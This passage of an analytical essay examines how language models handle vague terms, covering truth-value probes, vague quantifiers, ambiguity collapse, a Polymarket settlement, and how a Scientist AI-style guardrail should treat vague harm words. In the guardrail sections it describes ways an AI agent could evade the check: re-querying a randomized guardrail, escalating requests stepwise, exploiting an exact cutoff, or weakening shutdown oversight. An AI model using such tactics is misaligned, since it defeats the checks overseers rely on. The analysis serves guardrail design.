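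Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also object to the sum. A model may have too little support for either a statement or its negation, but a probe with only two classes must still call the statement true or false. Their probe adds a third class, "neither". It combines one classifier for each class and examines the whole statement, whereas most earlier probes use only the activations at the last word or punctuation mark. It can also return more than one label when it is uncertain.

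The researchers tested the new probe on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The two-class probes often confidently labeled "neither" statements true or false, even when they could abstain. The new probe did better, including on topics it had not trained on. The directions in the activations that marked truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, which they would be if a single scale ran from false to true. Pushing the activations along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct sentence endings more than that of random ones, so the direction affects what the models write.

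But the third class contains no borderline cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted statements with clear truth values, so they made their "neither" statements from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no information about Staakess, but it could have all the information there is about the 50 million storm and still be unable to classify the statement as true or false. The probe may therefore have learned to detect unfamiliar names or missing knowledge, and the results don't show that it would put a statement about a borderline storm in the same class.

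*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, comes slightly closer to a direct test. The researchers added statements from fiction, such as one about the city of Bikini Bottom, and again counted them as "neither". They then put 100 invented or fictional statements in front of a question and checked whether models still accepted true statements they had accepted before. With invented statements about cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of those true statements. In 12 of 21 models, the statements no longer accepted included a cluster of "borderline semantic relationships", such as "A violin is a string", which is labeled true in the data. This suggests that models' acceptance of borderline claims is less stable, but the analysis was exploratory, and the same models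 also stopped accepting statements about obscure words and technical terms. A direct test would give a model the costs of many storms and check whether its activations for "The damage was major" differ between borderline amounts and clear ones.

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) asked four models to score statements separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. For vague statements, the averages over 20 answers were 0.56, 0.35 and 0.24. The truth and falsity scores sum to 0.80, so they are not ordinary probabilities of a statement and its negation, which would sum to 1. They don't fit Field's model either, because the indeterminacy score would then be the remaining 0.20, not 0.35. The sample is too small to safely conclude more than that models will give three separate scores when asked.

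### How models use vague words

Other researchers have tested whether models apply vague words as people do. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, asked 203 people to rate on a slider how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs of 2 to 100 objects. Each person rated 100 photographs. Average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, while those for "few" and "a few" fell.

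The researchers then tested five models that process both images and text. In two of them, the probability of producing each sentence correlated moderately with the human ratings, at 0.21 to 0.54. When the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 100, most of the numerical answers were at or near the ends of the scale. These ratings were unrelated to the same models' probabilities of producing the sentences. A developer could therefore get two different cutoffs for "many" from one model, one from its probabilities of producing sentences and another from its ratings of them. Xiang and colleagues found hints of a similar split in people.

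Even when a model puts vague words in the right order, its cutoffs may differ from people's. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for increasing proportions, as people do, but GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many" and used "some" instead. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers. The models gave higher numbers than people do for negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable". If a reporter writes that more flooding is unlikely, a model with this bias would take her to mean a higher risk than she did.

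A vague word in an instruction forces the model to pick an exact amount. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation and recorded the share of time the model set. Tabach did the same with nine other words, including "substantially" and "drastically". The ten words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 percent, "moderately" to 45 percent, and "drastically" to 70 percent.

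Telling the model the current share changed the results. When the share was already 75 percent, all ten words led to 80 percent. At 89 percent, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. It always acted on the weakest words, while several stronger ones led it to do nothing. People also mean different amounts by "slightly" in different situations, so sensitivity to context is not a fault in itself, but a user who chose "drastically" over "slightly" presumably wanted the choice to affect the result. Tabach had no human answers for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which amounts were wrong.

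### Settling open terms silently

A model that turns "slightly" into 50 percent has chosen one meaning among many, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse" when the term has several legitimate interpretations and the model's choice bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. Their "ambiguity" includes vagueness. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue, instead of reviewing each book, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a librarian who gets only a yes or no doesn't learn that, or which passages make it one.

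People and institutions settle vague terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. They see a model's choice as different because one model may apply it to millions of questions, users may take a polished answer as final, and nobody can appeal against the choice as they could against a court's interpretation.

Disagreement among models can make a choice of interpretation visible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI to the same scenarios and disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85 percent of them. The study proposed tightening the rules until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement might be worse, because it would make a contested interpretation look like the only possible one. They have a point about vague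 words, since 20 models that all call the 50 million storm "major" may have learned the same habit from similar data.

Collapse can also spread through training data. Suppose a developer replaces the 100 annotators with a model that always labels damage of 50 million "major". The new dataset shows complete agreement where people split 60 to 40, and a model trained on it cannot recover the split.

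Alternatively, a system can ask the user what they mean. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies "soft" attributes. An essay's originality, for example, might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. The paper defines softness as how diverse a description's valid interpretations are, and distinguishes it from the problem of where to put a cutoff. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed about which descriptions were softer, and gave more interpretations of those they considered softer. The paper's system, AttriFy, estimates softness, asks questions when the estimate is high, and then writes a small program that computes the attribute for each text. The user can inspect and change the program.

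For "major damage", such questions could establish which kinds of harm the user cares about and what cutoff she would set. Holter and colleagues present the resulting programs as explicit working definitions and do not claim that these capture the one correct meaning.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Prediction markets have to settle vague questions because people have bet money on the answers. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed mostly in military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In late June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers, without a tie, to a NATO summit in The Hague. Several news organizations called the outfit a suit, but many traders said it wasn't. Everyone could see the photographs, so no further fact about the clothes would have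 ended the argument.

The market's rules said that a consensus of credible reporting would determine the answer. The answer therefore depended on how journalists described the clothes, but "consensus" and "credible" are vague too. Polymarket sends disputed questions to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote, and those with more tokens have more weight. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority, so they have a reason to predict how others will vote as well as to read the rules. In July, after trading in the market had passed 150 million dollars, the token holders settled the question as "No". Critics complained that people could vote on a question while holding bets on it.

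After the summit, a forecaster was in effect predicting that vote. Suppose she thought that 60 percent of English speakers would call the outfit a suit. She also gave a 0.5 probability that the voters would find a consensus in the news reports, and expected them to vote "Yes" with probability 0.7 if they found one and 0.1 if they did not. Her probability for "Yes" should then have been 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The 60 percent figure matters only as evidence of how journalists and voters might use the word.

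A developer who trained a model on settled markets would face the same choice as with the 100 annotators. Recording "Zelensky did not wear a suit" as a fact would teach the model that a vote had settled the meaning of "suit". Recording "UMA's token holders voted No" would be safer, for the same reason that the Scientist AI records assertions as communication acts.

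## How should a system act when its safety rule contains a vague word?

In the Scientist AI design, a guardrail checks whether releasing an answer would add too much to the risk of harm. It can check another AI's proposed actions in the same way. The designers first choose a harm event H, which has to be true or false, and a threshold α. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of H, by α or more.

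Suppose H is "The action causes major damage". If the action leads to H with probability 0.1, and blocking it triggers a fallback that leads to H with probability 0.01, then taking the action rather than blocking it raises the odds of H from 1:99 to 1:9. That is an elevenfold increase, or a rise of 2.4 in log-odds, so a guardrail with α = 2 blocks the action and one with α = 3 allows it.

The examples of H in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper contain vague words. In one, the system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. If shutting it down now takes 20 minutes instead of 5, someone who has timed it may still be unable to say whether that is a meaningful reduction. Another is a "severe" mental-health harm. A third is a concentration of resources in one actor "beyond a specified threshold", though here the designers must at least supply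 a number.

They say that people should choose H and can do so in ordinary language, because the posterior "can entertain multiple interpretations" and so support conservative decisions. Under semantic coverage, a dangerous reading keeps some probability and raises the estimated risk. But averaging over readings can also make a guardrail less strict. Suppose one system uses only a cutoff of 50 million dollars for "major", while another treats every cutoff from 40 to 60 million as equally likely. Averaging raises the probability of H from 0 to 0.1 for damage of 42 million, but lowers it from 1 to 0.9 for damage of 58 million.

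### Two actions with the same probability

Suppose one action, the gamble, has a 10 percent chance of causing 70 million dollars in damage and otherwise causes none. Another, the certain loss, is sure to cause 42 million dollars in damage. With the flat distribution for θ, both have a probability of 0.1 of causing major damage, so the guardrail has to treat them alike.

| | Gamble | Certain loss |
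|---|---|---|
| Cutoff model: probability of major damage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Degree theory: expected truth value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Degree theory: probability that "major" is at least half true | 0.1 | 0 |
| Supervaluationism: lower bound | 0.1 | 0 |
| Supervaluationism: upper bound | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average damage, in millions of dollars | 7 | 42 |

An epistemicist can defend treating the two actions equally, since each has a 10 percent chance of causing what the rule forbids. But that chance seems to matter little when the loss is certain, because the same houses flood whether θ is 41 million or 43 million. With the gamble, we don't know whether any houses will flood at all, and an engineer might be able to reduce that uncertainty before anyone acts.

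A degree theorist who uses expected truth values also treats the two alike. She could instead limit the probability that "The damage is major" is at least half true. That rule always allows the certain loss and in effect sets the cutoff at 50 million.

Supervaluationism distinguishes the two actions but doesn't determine which is worse. If the guardrail blocks any action with an upper bound above 0.2, it blocks the certain loss and allows the gamble. If it blocks any action with a lower bound above 0.05, it does the opposite.

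So the system should not automatically treat the gamble and the certain loss alike. Someone who wants to keep average damage low will prefer the gamble, and someone who mainly fears very large losses may prefer the certain loss. Both preferences depend on the dollar amounts, not on what "major" means.

### A hundred borderline actions

Suppose the system considers 100 actions that each cause 42 million in damage. The same cutoff applies to all of them, so either all 100 cause major damage or none do, and the probability that none do is 90 percent. A system that treated the cases as independent would get 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. Both calculations give an average of 10 major cases, so checking the average would not reveal the mistake. Multiplying is correct for 100 independent gambles, and at least one of those will almost certainly cause 70 million in damage.

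The correct calculation can still lead to a bad decision. Let H be "At least one of the system's actions has caused major damage", and suppose the guardrail has already allowed one action that caused 42 million dollars in damage. The probability of H is now 0.1. A second such action leaves it at 0.1, because the two actions cause equal damage and any cutoff for "major" includes both or neither. The log-odds do not rise, so the guardrail allows this action and the 98 after it. Together the 100 actions cause 4.2 billion dollars in damage.

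Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable releases can add up to a larger risk. They set a separate limit for the system's whole run of releases and suggest dividing it among the individual releases. This doesn't help here, because the whole run raises the probability of H only to 0.1. The designers would have to define H by total damage. Two of the actions would together cause 84 million in damage, which is clearly major.

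A shared cutoff could also cause many errors to occur together. To illustrate why training should rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that causes the harm only if it wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of comparable Predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers stress that the figures are illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the replies are borderline cases of "severe" harm, one misplaced cutoff could cause all the errors. Semantic anchoring might not prevent this, because a Predictor that favored high cutoffs for "severe" could still fit all the paraphrases and contradictions in its data.

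### Which reading should the system act on?

If a rule forbids major damage and an action would cause damage that is borderline major, it may be indeterminate what the system ought to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes this indeterminacy from not knowing what one ought to do.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) gives an example of how decision rules can lead to different choices. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine. Someone will walk out, but it will be indeterminate whether that person is Alpha. A broker offers to make that person rich if Alpha pays a small sum now, which he would otherwise spend on a party. The table gives the value of each choice to Alpha.

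| | If the person is Alpha | If the person is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Averaging the two columns with equal weights gives 0 for paying and −40 for refusing, so Alpha should pay. If he instead picks the option with the best worst case, he should refuse, because −90 is better than −100. The Caprice rule allows either choice, because each is best under one precise reading of the vague word.

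**Averaging** requires weights for the precisifications, and how people use the word may not determine them. The flat distribution gives the certain loss a probability of 0.1, and a guardrail with an α of 2 blocks the action. If the weights instead follow a bell curve centered on 50 million with a standard deviation of 4 million, the probability is about 0.02. The log-odds then rise by only 0.8, and the same guardrail allows the action. The designers' choice of weights therefore determines whether the action is allowed, although neither choice conflicts with any fact about the damage.

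A system that **acts on the worst reading** doesn't need exact weights. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 does this by estimating the probability that an output violates "at least one plausible interpretation" of a safety rule. The certain loss violates the reading with a cutoff of 41 million, so its probability is 1 and the guardrail blocks it. The gamble's probability of a violation is still 0.1.

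In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to make this kind of caution less extreme. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members' estimates of harm are averaged, the others could outvote that member, while using the highest estimate gives a safe upper limit. To account for plausibility, their method multiplies each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product.

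Weighting by plausibility may make no difference when the word is vague. Each cutoff for "major" gives a certain loss a harm probability of either 0 or 1. Suppose only a strict cutoff counts the loss as major, and its plausibility is one in a million. Its plausibility times its harm probability is 0.000001, which is more than 0, so the method selects that cutoff and treats major damage as certain. The method's guarantee also assumes that enough data will single out the true theory, but theories that differ only about where "major" begins predict the same observations.

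The worst-reading rule can block everything. If the possible cutoffs follow a bell curve, every amount of damage counts as major on some cutoff, however improbable. The designers must therefore decide which cutoffs are plausible, and if the lowest they accept is 40 million, they have chosen 40 million as the cutoff.

Blocking can also be dangerous. Suppose a dam operator can release water, which will certainly cause 42 million in damage, or hold it back, with a 10 percent chance that the dam fails and causes 70 million. A guardrail that acts on the worst reading and allows a risk of at most 0.05 forbids both. Bengio and colleagues assume in their 2026 design that withholding is the safe default, and they say that other situations need a separate analysis. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a study of what output filters can enforce, points out that withholding information may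 also keep people from recognizing a danger or fixing a faulty policy.

**Using any admissible reading** has the opposite fault. An AI agent that wants approval for 59 million in damage can always appeal to a cutoff of 59.5 million. Williams also considers choosing a reading at random, with chances that match the weights. The guardrail would then have a 10 percent chance of blocking damage of 42 million and a 90 percent chance of blocking damage of 58 million. But if it chose a new reading for each request, an agent that asked 20 times to cause 58 million in damage would have an 88 percent chance of getting approval at least once.

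Williams found a similar problem in Alpha's case. Suppose Alpha pays 100 dollars, and the broker then offers him 50 dollars to cancel the deal. Paying is best if the person who walks out is Alpha, and canceling is best if it is someone else. If Alpha does both, he loses 50 dollars whoever it is. Williams concludes that a series of choices must keep to one precisification, meaning one exact reading of the vague term. In practice, each choice rules out the readings that would have made it wrong.

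If the guardrail blocked damage of 58 million, that would rule out every higher cutoff, so asking again would not help. Allowing 42 million would rule out every cutoff at or below that amount. Under Caprice, an agent could then ask for slightly more damage each time until it reached 59 million. If the guardrail chooses at random among the remaining cutoffs, the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting that far without a refusal, the same as if it had made a single request for 59 million. But the Predictor has no memory between queries, so the surrounding code would have to record past decisions. Separate copies of the system might also settle on different cutoffs and treat identical requests differently, and there would be no reason to give the people affected.

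Williams suggests that a permissible choice might still be reckless or overcautious, and that the worst-case rule describes how to avoid recklessness. On that view, designers should choose a rule partly based on which mistake would do more harm in their setting.

### Rewriting the rule

Designers can avoid much of this by asking the Predictor what the damage would cost, without using the word "major". It would predict a 10 percent chance of 70 million in damage for the gamble and a certainty of 42 million for the other action. The guardrail could then weigh these amounts, perhaps counting very large losses more heavily. Surveyors could later check the predictions.

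A dollar figure leaves out deaths and days without power, however, and "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to shut a system down has no obvious unit. Designers could list signs that are easier to check, such as whether the system has copied its weights to an outside server, but an agent might weaken oversight in a way the list omits. People may also come to rely too much on the measure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example of law school rankings. Before rankings became dominant, applicants visited schools, compared their missions, and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards they could rely on the ranking instead. A safety team with a single damage figure might similarly stop asking what other harms matter.

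A designer could instead keep the word and define it exactly, for example by setting "major damage" at a total of 45 million dollars or more. The probability of major damage is then 0 for the certain loss and 0.1 for the gamble. An exact rule can be easier to enforce. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop each one can exactly enforce a rule that names the harmful actions, but obeying a specified rule does not make the wider activity safe. An agent could plan for 44.9 million in damage, which obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. Lowering the cutoff to 40 million covers every borderline case, but it also forbids actions whose damage many people would not call major.

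Designers could also have the system report the probability and the range of readings, and let a person decide. For the certain loss, the system would report that the cost is 42 million, that this counts as major only if the cutoff is 42 million or less, and that the probability is 0.1, along with the weights behind it. For the gamble, it would report that the possible damage is major on every reading and has a 10 percent chance of happening. This would show the person that there is a choice to make, which a model hides if it settles the vague term silently.

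To find the range of readings, designers could test the rule on concrete cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has a language model write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. The more people would disagree about these scenarios, the more ambiguous it considers the policy. But some disagreement is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by unclear policies or different values from disagreement caused by failures to follow the task. For example, annotators asked to judge a safe reply may disagree because the user's question was unsafe. Such failures should not widen the reported range.

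Reporting the range takes time, and nobody can review every action of a fast system. The reviewer has no further fact to settle the borderline case, but she can consider why the rule exists, who would bear the damage and what the alternatives are. Her time is best spent on rules such as the one about "meaningfully" reducing oversight, where no measured quantity can replace the vague word and withholding could do harm. Where withholding would do little harm, the guardrail can act on the strictest reading that the designers consider plausible.
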